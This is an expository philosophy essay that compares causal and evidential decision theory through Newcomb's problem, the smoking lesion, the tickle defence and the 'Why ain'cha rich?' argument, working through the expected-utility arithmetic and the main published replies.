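# Causal decision theory and policies that do not maximise evidential expected utility

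## Evidential and causal expected utility, and what a policy is

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when the results are uncertain. The usual answer is to maximise expected utility. One multiplies each possible outcome's utility (a number for how much one wants it) by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both use this rule but differ in which probabilities go into the sum. EDT uses the probability of each outcome given that one takes the option. CDT counts only what the option might cause, so an option gets no credit for good things that it merely indicates.

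Maximising evidential expected utility and maximising causal expected utility usually lead to the same choice, since an act that is a sign of a good result is usually one because it helps to cause that result. But philosophers have built cases in which an act is a sign of a good result without helping to cause it. In those cases, a follower of CDT chooses options that are associated with a worse result on average, by that person's own probabilities. Philosophers have argued for over fifty years about whether a rational person could choose that way, and the argument is hard to follow without the two formulas.

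### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought up the case that started the dispute, in 1960 according to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from the mathematician David Kruskal, a friend of both men. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a paper that made it famous.

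A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. The person knows all of this, and knows that the predictor is very good. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, supposes a being that has never, so far as the chooser knows, wrongly predicted the chooser's decisions, and that has often correctly predicted what other people do in this situation. The predictor has finished by the time the person chooses, so the choice cannot change what is in the box.

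| | The opaque box holds the million | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column. An option that does better than another in every state of the world *dominates* it, and it seems clear that nobody should take a dominated option.

The principle needs a restriction, though. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. She wrongly treats passing and failing as independent of studying. Schwarz gives her a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8; if she doesn't, passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6, although not studying is better both if she passes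 and if she fails.

So dominance is a safe guide only when the states do not depend on the options, and "depend" can mean two things. A state is *probabilistically* independent of an act if learning that the act was performed would not change the state's probability. It is *causally* independent of the act if the act does not affect whether the state obtains. The student's states are not independent in either sense. The content of Newcomb's opaque box is causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice, because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there but does not put it there. An option *causally dominates* another if it does better in every state and the choice cannot affect which state obtains. Two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing. A defender of EDT can accept this and still deny that the dominance principle applies to the case.

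### The two formulas

We can state both theories neatly using the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a *dependency hypothesis*, a complete statement of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. The agent is usually unsure which dependency hypothesis is true, but Lewis showed that the agent's present act has no influence over which one is. Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem, and we can call them Full and Empty. Under Full, one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. Under Empty, one-boxing would yield nothing and two-boxing $1,000.

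Let K range over the dependency hypotheses, let P be the agent's probabilities, and let u(A & K) be the utility of taking option A when K is true. Then:

**Evidential expected utility:** V(A) = Σ P(K given A) × u(A & K)

**Causal expected utility:** U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

EDT is the rule to maximise V, and CDT is the rule to maximise U. The definitions of V and U differ only in the phrase "given A". V measures how good the news that one had taken the option would be, while U measures how well the option would serve one's ends, averaged over the circumstances one might be in.

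The letters come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defined U differently. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), they held that a person weighing a decision should consider propositions of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen", which they called counterfactuals. Their U weights each outcome by the probability of the matching counterfactual. The idea goes back to Robert Stalnaker's 1972 letter to Lewis. In Newcomb's problem, it gives the same result as Lewis's formula. The choice has no effect on the prediction, so the probability that the box would be full if one were to take both equals the probability that it is full.

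The two versions can differ where chance is involved. If a coin is never tossed, it may be false that it would have landed heads if tossed and also false that it would have landed tails. The probabilities of the two counterfactuals then do not add up to one. Lewis's version avoids this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the different versions make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

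### The arithmetic

Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever way the person chooses, and that utility rises in step with dollars. For V, the probability of Full is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing:

V(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For U, write q for the person's probability that the box is full, whatever it happens to be:

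U(one-box) = q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q

U(two-box) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 for every value of q. That is causal dominance again, in the form of an average.

The size of q still matters for understanding the dispute, and it depends on what the person expects to do. For example, if the predictor is 90% accurate, someone who is sure they will two-box should think the box is probably empty.

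| Person's view of the coming choice | q | U(one-box) | U(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to two-box | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| Could go either way | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Certain to one-box | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |

A convinced two-boxer (top row) expects to leave with $101,000 on average, which is also what EDT's formula gives for two-boxing. The two theories therefore give the same average payoff for two-boxers, but different values for one-boxing. One-boxing is worth $900,000 by V but $100,000 by U, because leaving the $1,000 behind would not have put anything in the opaque box.

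V favours one-boxing when the predictor's reliability, r, is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. V(one-box) is $1,000,000r, and V(two-box) is $1,001,000(1 − r) + $1,000r, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r. The first exceeds the second when $2,000,000r is more than $1,001,000. If she is better at predicting one type of chooser than the other, V favours one-boxing when her two success rates add up to more than 1.001. In both cases, one-boxing has to raise the probability of the million by more than 0.001, which is the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

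At the other extreme, if the predictor is perfect, V is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. U is still $1,000 higher for two-boxing. Some philosophers think that certainty changes the problem, since the only possible outcomes are then $1,000,000 and $1,000. The causal reply is that a one-boxer who was certain to get the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this reply to Howard Sobel, among others.

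The restriction to dependency hypotheses matters a great deal. Suppose someone instead divides the possibilities into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and puts those unconditional probabilities into the formula for U. The results are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, the same as for V. A causal decision theorist will object that this division is illegitimate because the forecast has already been made, so the choice is what makes the predictor right or wrong. An evidential decision theorist can answer that the division is legitimate because the predictor has a 90% chance of being right on either choice. As Schwarz remarks, each camp accuses the other of something like the student's mistake. V is the same on any division of the possibilities that is fine enough to settle everything the agent cares about. U can vary between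 such divisions, so anyone using it needs some prior grasp of what causes what.

### How philosophers divide

Two-boxing can be defended without a formula. Schwarz imagines that the chooser has a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better. The friend will signal to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the chooser knows the advice without looking at the signal. It would be odd to go against what a fully informed friend is certain to recommend. However, almost everyone who one-boxes leaves with a million, and many take this as proof that two-boxing is irrational.

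Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. In the latest PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, from 2020, 39.03% of the 1,071 people who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% towards one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). The shares add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Decision theorists favoured two boxes much more strongly, with 73% of the 48 in the survey choosing two and 21% choosing one. That is a small group, and people who find CDT attractive may be more likely to take up the subject.

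EDT and CDT can also disagree in cases without boxes or uncanny predictors. Two prisoners who cannot communicate each choose whether to confess. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does. Suppose they think so much alike that each is 80% confident the other will make the same choice. Counting each year as −1, V is −4 for confessing and −2.4 for silence, so EDT favours silence, while CDT favours confessing because neither prisoner's choice affects the other's. In both stories, one option is worse in every circumstance but is a sign that the circumstances are good.

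### Policies

A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each situation of a given kind. "Take both boxes whenever a predictor has already filled them" is a policy, and "maximise U" and "maximise V" are policies of the widest kind. A policy is *non-evidential* if some available alternative has higher evidential expected utility. For someone facing a 90% predictor, two-boxing is non-evidential by a margin of $799,000. For someone who thinks the predictor is only guessing, two-boxing is not non-evidential, since V is $501,000 for two-boxing and $500,000 for one-boxing. Whether a policy is non-evidential therefore depends on the chooser's probabilities as well as on the act. Following a non-evidential policy doesn't imply a mistake about the odds, since the two-boxer and the one-boxer may agree on every probability in the problem.

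People can follow a policy in two ways. One is to decide each case afresh. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells describes two agents, Eva and Casey, who face Newcomb's problem once a month for many months. Eva always takes one box and Casey always takes both. Each time, they believe the decision is a one-off, and between rounds they forget their earlier choices and the results. Otherwise Eva might have an ordinary causal reason to take one box, which is to influence next month's prediction. Each agent's policy is therefore just the pattern in their separate decisions. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Eva averages $900,000 a month and Casey $101,000. Wells notes that the "expected return" on an option is the same as its evidential expected value.

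The other way is to adopt a plan once, ahead of time, and then carry it out. Here we assess the choice of plan, and its timing can matter a great deal, since someone who settles on a plan before the predictor makes her forecast may influence the forecast. A causal decision theorist can therefore grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. So an argument that a sensible person would plan to take one box does not by itself show that Casey chooses badly, because Casey made no plan and the predictor has already filled the boxes.

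## The argument against causal decision theory and its factual premise

Eva, who always takes one box, earns $799,000 a month more on average than Casey, who always takes both. A critic who wants to turn this gap into an argument against CDT has to show that CDT really does recommend Casey's policy, and that following such a policy is irrational. The full argument runs:

1. In some possible case, CDT recommends a non-evidential policy. (The factual premise.)
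2. Following a non-evidential policy is irrational. (The normative premise.)
3. So in some possible case, CDT gives irrational advice.

One case is enough to establish the factual premise. The case can be hypothetical, because a theory of rational choice is supposed to give good advice in any situation a person could be in.

The most famous argument of this form is the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which faults CDT because its followers foreseeably end up poorer. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, describe it as the best-known argument for EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes the four-line version from their published article of 2012, with small changes of wording. In outline:

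1. One-boxing has higher average returns than two-boxing in Newcomb problems.
2. Everyone can see that line 1 is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT "is committed to the foreseeably worse option for anyone facing Newcomb's problem".

All four lines belong to the factual premise. In a separate sentence, Ahmed and Price add the normative premise that if everyone knows that the strategy CDT rules out will do better on average, then it is rational to play that strategy. Philosophers have defended other forms of the normative premise, but none of them matters unless CDT and EDT actually conflict.

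Line 1 is about average returns, whereas the factual premise is about the chooser's own conditional probabilities. These usually match, since someone who knows that the predictor gets 90% of choices right will probably be 90% confident that she is right about their own choice. But a person may know something about themselves that makes the average a poor guide to their own case.

The premise also depends on what counts as CDT. Weatherson argues that CDT now names a family of theories, which disagree about many cases where neither option is better whatever the prediction. But he takes it as definitional that CDT recommends an option if it is better on either prediction and the choice does not affect the prediction. Every version of CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, provided the choice does not affect what is in the opaque box. Someone who denies the factual premise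 can argue that EDT also recommends taking both boxes, or that the choice does affect what is in the opaque box and CDT recommends taking only that box.

### Why EDT might also recommend two boxes

Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated follower of EDT would take both boxes. His argument is easiest to follow in the smoking lesion case, which Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, describes using a gene. Suppose that smoking does not cause lung cancer, but that a certain gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, so smokers get cancer more often than other people. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who would enjoy it. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking is a sign of the gene.

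Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 500 have the gene, and that everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does. Of those with the gene, 400 feel an urge to smoke, as do 100 of those without it. Whether or not they have the gene, 90% of people who feel the urge smoke, as do 10% of people who don't feel the urge. Cancer has a utility of −100, and smoking adds 10.

There are then 500 smokers, of whom 370 have the gene, and 500 abstainers, of whom 130 have it. Someone who knows only these totals should give herself a 74% chance of having the gene if she smokes and a 26% chance if she doesn't. But she can also notice whether she feels the urge.

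| What she knows about her urge | Chance of gene if she smokes | Chance of gene if she abstains | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 26% | −64 | −26 |
| She feels it | 80% | 80% | −70 | −80 |
| She doesn't feel it | 20% | 20% | −10 | −20 |

Once she knows about her urge, smoking is better by 10 either way, the value of the pleasure. The gene affects smoking only through the urge. Among people who feel the urge, those with the gene are therefore no more likely to smoke than those without it, so the smokers are no more likely to have the gene than the non-smokers. Her urge is already bad news, and smoking adds no more. Decision theorists say that the urge *screens off* the act from the gene.

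So smokers do worse on average, but smoking still maximises evidential expected utility for someone who knows her own urges. Price and Liu (2018) make a similar point in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* about people who give up smoking to lower their chance of cancer. These people have the gene as often as smokers do and miss out on the pleasure, so one cannot object to CDT on the grounds that its followers are less healthy than they are.

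In Newcomb's problem, a literal sensation could do the same job. If a chooser's little finger tickled whenever the million was in the box, the tickle would tell her all she needed to know, and her choice would be no further evidence. Eells's argument is therefore called the tickle defence. There is no such tickle in the usual story, but Eells thought that a rational chooser always has a substitute, her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a *metatickle*. His argument goes like this:

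1. Something about the chooser is a common cause of her choice and the prediction. Otherwise, the predictor could not be so reliable.
2. In a rational person, this common cause can influence the choice only by influencing her beliefs and desires.
3. The chooser knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. So, given what she knows, her choice tells her nothing more about the common cause, or about the opaque box.

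If that is right, the chance of the million is the same whichever option she takes. V then equals U for each option, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

Step 2 is hard to accept in this case. Eva and Casey could have the same beliefs and desires and still choose differently, because one maximises V and the other maximises U. A good predictor might tell them apart by finding out how they reason. Khan reports that Eells suggested a rational agent will expect whatever made him rational, such as his training and genes, to overwhelm any influence of the common cause on how he decides. But the predictor might be examining those same factors.

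Another problem is that people don't always do what they choose to do. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses Bas van Fraassen's version of the prisoners' dilemma, in which each prisoner thinks he might choose to confess but then stay silent, or the reverse. Each also thinks that his slips are correlated with the other prisoner's, although neither prisoner's slips cause the other's. The slips do not come from his beliefs, desires or deliberation, so no amount of knowledge about those will screen off the correlation.

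Suppose a prisoner is almost sure that he and the other prisoner will both choose to confess, and that slips nearly always come in pairs. If he ends up silent, he has slipped, so the other has probably slipped too and each will serve one year. If he confesses, the other has probably confessed too and each will serve five years. Silence therefore has the higher V, but CDT still recommends confessing.

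Eells and Elliott Sober argued in 1986 that a person should regard the direction of his slips as random. In their view, if he thinks something will pull his act into line with the correlation however he deliberates, he shouldn't treat his problem as one for a theory of rational choice. They added that EDT goes wrong only to the extent that such a theory doesn't apply. Armendt replies that correlated slips can be far from making deliberation pointless. This seems right, since a prisoner who slips one time in twenty still has good reason to think about what to choose.

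Eells also said too little about how a chooser comes to know her beliefs and desires, which may change as she thinks. Brian Skyrms's model of this deliberation raised a problem for the tickle defence. Suppose a chooser starts out undecided and gives the million a probability of 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. Taking one box has the higher V, so she becomes more confident that she will do that. As her confidence grows, her choice gives her less evidence about the million, and the gap between the two probabilities shrinks. When the gap reaches 0.001, the two options have the same V and she stops. If she became any surer of taking one box, taking both would have the higher V, and her confidence would fall again. She therefore ends up nearly certain to take one box, whereas Eells wanted her to take both.

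Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one assumption of Skyrms's model, that the gap closes only as the chooser becomes certain of an act. Huttegger assumes instead that she expects the gap to be closed by the time she finishes deliberating, even if she is still undecided then. The two probabilities keep moving towards each other while she thinks, and stay equal once they meet. The stopping point near one-boxing disappears because the gap goes on shrinking below 0.001. V comes to favour two boxes, and she ends up certain to take both. Huttegger concludes that the theories conflict only when a decision maker "expects not to be fully effective as an agent". Armendt's prisoners, who can't count on doing what they choose, seem to fit that description.

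However, Huttegger's result depends on the correlation fading as the chooser thinks, and she might have good evidence that it doesn't. Suppose that many people have thought about the problem as carefully as she has, and that 90% of those who then took one box found the million, while 90% of those who took both found the opaque box empty. It is hard to see why thinking carefully should convince her that her choice is no longer evidence of what the opaque box contains.

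Agreement about Newcomb's problem would not refute the factual premise, since one case elsewhere is enough to make it true. Khan tests Huttegger's method on Death in Damascus. In this problem, Death has predicted where a traveller will be tomorrow and will be waiting for her there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing costs 1. If Death is right 99% of the time, V is 0.1 for staying and −0.9 for fleeing, so EDT recommends staying. A follower of CDT has trouble settling on either option, because each looks worse than the other as soon as she expects to take it. Some causal decision theorists say that she should let a chance device decide, with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. Khan shows that Huttegger's method does not straightforwardly lead EDT to the same answer. The result depends on exactly how the correlation fades during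 deliberation, whereas in Newcomb's problem this makes no difference.

### Why CDT might recommend one box

The other way to deny the factual premise is to find a causal route from the choice to the opaque box, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks we can. The statistician Radford Neal summarises Spohn's view in a footnote to *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). On this view, the chooser has already made her decision before the prediction, even if she first considers the question afterwards, because thinking about it only reveals a view she already had. If so, the decision precedes the prediction and can influence it in the ordinary way. Deciding to take one box then helps to put the million in the opaque box, so CDT recommends one-boxing.

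Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend a closely related view with an analogy from golf. A golfer follows through after the ball has gone, but if she tries to spare a sore shoulder by stopping the club as soon as she has hit the ball, she will hit one bad shot after another, because the start of a swing is not independent of its end. Viger and colleagues think that a rational person's mental states are connected over time in the same way, so that being examined by the predictor and choosing a box are parts of a single process. They deny that a one-boxer who found the million would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes.

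Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. The golf analogy also seems too weak to support the argument. A golfer who plans to stop early spoils her swing, but one who swings normally and stops for some reason after the ball has gone has still hit it well. So the analogy gives a chooser a reason to plan, before the prediction, to take one box, which a causal decision theorist can grant. It gives her no reason to carry out the plan if she can still take either option afterwards. If she can't, because her earlier decision has settled what she will do, there is little point in asking what she should do in front of the boxes.

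Price and Liu question whether the causal facts in Newcomb's problem are what they seem. They begin with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before he opens an envelope, it never contains a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a cost of tuppence each time he says "Click!". This turns the example into a Newcomb problem, because the sender has already posted the letter and the man saves tuppence by staying quiet whether or not there is a bill inside.

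Dummett first called the link between the word and the letter "quasi-causal", but ten years later he was willing to speak of backwards causation. If the word does cause there to be no bill, CDT recommends saying it. Likewise, if one-boxing causes the predictor to have filled the box, CDT recommends one-boxing. Someone who accepts this unusual causal story can also reject the obvious objection that a one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, since they can say that the predictor would then have left the box empty.

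So how should a causal decision theorist decide what causes what? Price and Liu think that both of the available answers are bad for her:

- She can use a test that does not mention rational action, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. She then has to explain why a rational person should be guided by causation in that sense, when people who ignore it foreseeably get richer.
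- She can say that A causes B just when it would be rational for someone who wanted B to do A in order to get it. She then has to know whether one-boxing is rational before she can say what it causes, so she can't use the causal facts to show that it is irrational.

They also think she can't escape by stipulating that causation works normally in the story. She may stipulate that the story involves no unusual causation in her preferred sense, but this repeats the first answer, and she still has to explain why that sense matters.

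This is a serious challenge to two-boxers, but it weakens the factual premise less than it may seem to. On the first answer, CDT still recommends two boxes, so the factual premise is true, and the challenge is about whether CDT's advice is rational. On the second, CDT may recommend one box, and the factual premise may fail in Newcomb's problem. But a two-boxer can't use that to defend CDT, because she would have to give up two-boxing. An earlier paper, Price's (2011) *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, offered a compromise, on which it is rational to take one box in the most "supernatural" versions of the problem and to agree with causal decision theorists in more realistic cases.

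### A predictor who could exist

A version of the problem with an ordinary predictor would help. Ahmed himself has written that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem. In 2018 the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez challenged anyone who thinks the problem threatens EDT to fully describe a case in which a rational person could have the probabilities it requires.

Neal takes up this challenge in a paper from August 2026. Participants enter a facility, where the predictor examines them and may also look at facts about their past, such as their age, course grades and place of birth. She uses statistical patterns to predict who will take one box, and fills the boxes. The participants then go to another room, with pencil, paper and plenty of time, and decide. The experiment needs only existing technology, but Neal doubts that anyone will ever run it, for practical, ethical and financial reasons.

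The predictor can rely on statistics because she only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss for one-boxing to have the higher V. If she is right 60% of the time, V is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two. Neal argues that it is rational to take both boxes in such cases, as CDT recommends, so he accepts the factual premise and rejects the normative one.

Neal treats nearly perfect predictors differently, because he thinks they could be that accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts. On some views of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious, and a participant could not tell whether she was real or simulated. If she is the simulation, her choice determines what goes into the box, so Neal argues that CDT and EDT both recommend taking only that box. He acknowledges that one might think this breaks the rules of the problem. If he is right, critics of CDT cannot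 use the version of the case in which one-boxing looks most attractive, and have to rely on versions in which the predictor is often wrong.

Neal also has to protect his modest predictor case from the tickle defence. If the predictor relied only on whether people had studied decision theory, and the participants knew this, each of them could work out what was in the box, and taking one box would give them no further evidence about its contents. Neal therefore requires that nothing a participant knows should noticeably change how likely the prediction is to be correct, given either choice. This includes what they know about the predictor's method and about their own deliberation, such as a first inclination to take one box.

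### What the factual premise requires

For CDT to recommend a non-evidential policy in Newcomb's problem, the description of the case has to include at least these conditions:

- The choice does not influence the prediction, in whatever sense of causation CDT uses. The predictor can't see the future, and she fills the boxes before the chooser deliberates.
- The chooser can still take either option, and can change her mind after the predictor has finished.
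- Taking one box raises her probability for the million by more than 0.001. It still does so after she has taken into account everything she knows about her inclinations, her beliefs and desires, and the way she reasons.
- She cares only about the money in this round, and does not expect her choice to affect any later prediction.

These conditions seem consistent, and if they are, the factual premise is true. The third is the most demanding, because it requires the predictor to detect something about the chooser that she can't detect herself. A defender of Eells could answer that an ideally rational person would know her own mind too well for this to happen. But CDT is supposed to apply to people who don't know themselves perfectly, and it recommends that they take both boxes too.

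## Whether a foreseeably better return makes a policy rational

If CDT does recommend Casey's policy of always taking both boxes, a critic still has to show that following it is irrational. The natural argument for this is hard to base on a premise that a causal decision theorist has any reason to accept. The argument is that people choose in order to get what they want, so a way of choosing that foreseeably gets them less must be a bad one.

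### Expected return

The simplest premise is that an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return, which only one-boxing does in Newcomb's problem. Wells sets out this argument in order to reject it. Expected return is V, so the premise says that rational people maximise V. Causal decision theorists deny this, so the argument gives people who doubt EDT no reason to change their minds.

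The premise is more contentious than it looks, because "expected" is ambiguous. An option's *actual value* is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent took it. As Spencer and Wells note in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, V and U are both expectations of actual value. V is the actual value the agent expects the option to have on the supposition that she takes it, and U is the actual value she expects it to have without that supposition. For a convinced two-boxer facing a 90% predictor, one-boxing has a V of $900,000 and a U of $100,000, and either figure could be called its expected return. V and U are equal in most everyday choices, which may be why the premise seems obviously true.

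One-boxers sometimes defend V by appealing to the long run. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Erica points out that the more often someone plays, the more likely their average winnings are to be close to V. The result of a single choice is uncertain, but she is almost certain how many repeated choices would turn out. She also thinks that if an option is rational to choose once, it is rational to choose repeatedly.

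Chloe replies that each choice has no effect on later predictions, so the predictor could make all of her predictions before the first round. The total money available to Erica over the whole run would then be fixed before she chose anything. If one-boxing did influence later predictions, Chloe would reconsider, but that would be a different problem. The long run therefore removes luck, but Erica and Chloe still disagree about whether Erica's choices deserve credit for money that was already there.

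### What everyone can foresee

Ahmed and Price start from the premise that it is rational to play a strategy if everyone knows it will do better on average. They don't mention expected return in this premise. It looks like an appeal to a track record, which anyone could check without first choosing between V and U.

Policies that EDT and CDT both reject can also have the better track record. Gallow's dialogue includes an example, which goes back to Gibbard and Harper, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put a million dollars in the left box if she expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Erica and Chloe find their left boxes empty, take both boxes, and leave with $1,000 each. Fred finds the million and takes only the left box. Erica and Chloe agree that Fred made a mistake, because he could see the extra $1,000 and left it behind. But people like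 Fred will tend to be much richer than Erica or Chloe. If Erica's riches in the original problem show that Chloe is irrational, then Fred's riches seem to show that Erica is irrational too.

Erica answers that she and Fred faced different choices. She thinks two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred saw a million and she saw an empty box, whereas she and Chloe had the same evidence when they faced the opaque box. Gallow notes that this agrees with the view in Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). According to Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post about the book, Ahmed also counts a result as foreseeable only if the agent could foresee it from her own evidence when she chooses. Someone looking at an empty box can't foresee leaving with a million, whatever she does.

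Schwarz objects that this restriction brings back the premise about V. Ahmed is now judging a policy by its expected payoff at the time of decision, calculated from conditional probabilities, which is EDT's standard. A defender of Ahmed could reply that the restriction is reasonable for another reason, since we shouldn't criticise people for ignoring what they couldn't have known. That is true, but CDT meets this requirement too, because U depends only on the agent's own probabilities and utilities. A rule about which evidence counts therefore doesn't settle whether to maximise U or V.

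Without the restriction, the premise would also support choices that are not rational. As Schwarz points out, everyone who flies first class is rich and most people who fly economy are comparatively poor, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. There are also games in which followers of EDT foreseeably do worse than followers of some versions of CDT. Weatherson thinks that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases where the first foreseeably does better and cases where the second does, so it means little that one of them does better in a particular problem.

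### Why the one-boxers are rich

Wells thinks the argument against CDT works better as an inference to the best explanation:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So EDT gives rational advice in Newcomb's problem, and CDT gives irrational advice.

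This version starts with a fact that both sides accept, and it doesn't assume that rational people maximise V. A causal decision theorist who rejects the conclusion has to explain the fact in another way.

The standard causal explanation of why two-boxers end up poorer comes from Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis and the philosopher James Joyce later endorsed it. On this view, the predictor rewards a type of person in advance, so two-boxers have worse opportunities, though they make the most of them. Nearly every two-boxer finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $1,000, the most she could have got. Nearly every one-boxer finds the million there and could have left with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Lewis held that the one-boxer's choice was irrational but "richly pre-rewarded".

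Wells supports this explanation with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes and the options are the same, but an observer has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged that the person had blue eyes, and nothing if he judged that they didn't. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue ends up much richer, but Blue forgoes $1,000 every time and Green couldn't have done better.

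We can choose numbers that give Bluecomb the same averages as Newcomb's problem. Suppose 500 people have blue eyes and 500 don't, 90% of the blue-eyed people take one box, 90% of the others take both, and the observer never makes a mistake.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue eyes | 450 people get $1,000,000 each | 50 people get $1,001,000 each |
| Other eyes | 50 people get nothing | 450 people get $1,000 each |
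| Average | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The one-boxers are $799,000 better off on average, even though taking both boxes pays $1,000 more within each row. The gap exists only because more of the one-boxers have blue eyes.

Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans the agent's brain and fills the opaque box if it finds a certain neural property. One-boxers tend to have the property and two-boxers tend to lack it. He thinks the one-boxers' wealth has the same kind of explanation as Blue's, with the neural property in place of eye colour.

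But the people in Bluecomb know their own eye colour, so their choices give them no further evidence about the opaque box. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, nobody knows whether she has the neural property until she chooses, and even then her choice is only evidence about it. An evidentialist can accept everything Wells says about Blue and Green and conclude that we should compare only people who have the same evidence. Bluecomb shows that a large, predictable gap in wealth need not reflect a gap in rationality, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is irrational.

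We sometimes judge people's choices by how they turn out on average, and Wells wants to preserve this practice. In his Coin Toss, a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The player can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for nothing. Watson always takes it for nothing, gaining $6,000 or losing $4,000, for an average gain of $1,000. Dudley always buys it, gaining $3,000 or losing $7,000, for an average loss of $2,000. Dudley is poorer because he chooses badly. He finds the cheque as often as Watson does, but he needlessly pays $3,000 each time, which is exactly the gap between their averages.

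Wells concludes that average wealth is a guide to rationality only when people have equal opportunities. How well someone does depends on both her decision and her circumstances, by which he means Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which her decision can't affect. We don't praise people for lucky circumstances, so we should check that the groups we compare don't differ systematically in theirs. The groups differ in this way in Bluecomb and Newcomb's problem, but not in Coin Toss.

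### Ahmed's objections to the causal reply

In his book, Ahmed grants that a two-boxer always does better than she would have done by taking one box, but he thinks this "looks beside the point". He thinks causal decision theorists have only an intuition that rationality depends on what would have happened if one had acted otherwise, and that they hold on to it despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore such considerations do better.

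Schwarz accepts that evidentialists do better in the sense that the predictor gives them better boxes to choose from. Someone who could adopt their way of thinking before the prediction should do so, but nobody in Newcomb's problem faces that decision. If both groups were given the same boxes, causal decision theorists would always leave with $1,000 more than evidentialists. Schwarz also thinks that evidentialists rely on an intuition of their own, that what will be true if one acts in a certain way matters even when respecting it means giving up a guaranteed $1,000.

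He illustrates the point about unequal choices with a dinner party. The host lets guests who have endorsed CDT order from a five-star menu, and offers guests who have endorsed EDT a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread. The CDT guests will eat much better, but this is no evidence for CDT.

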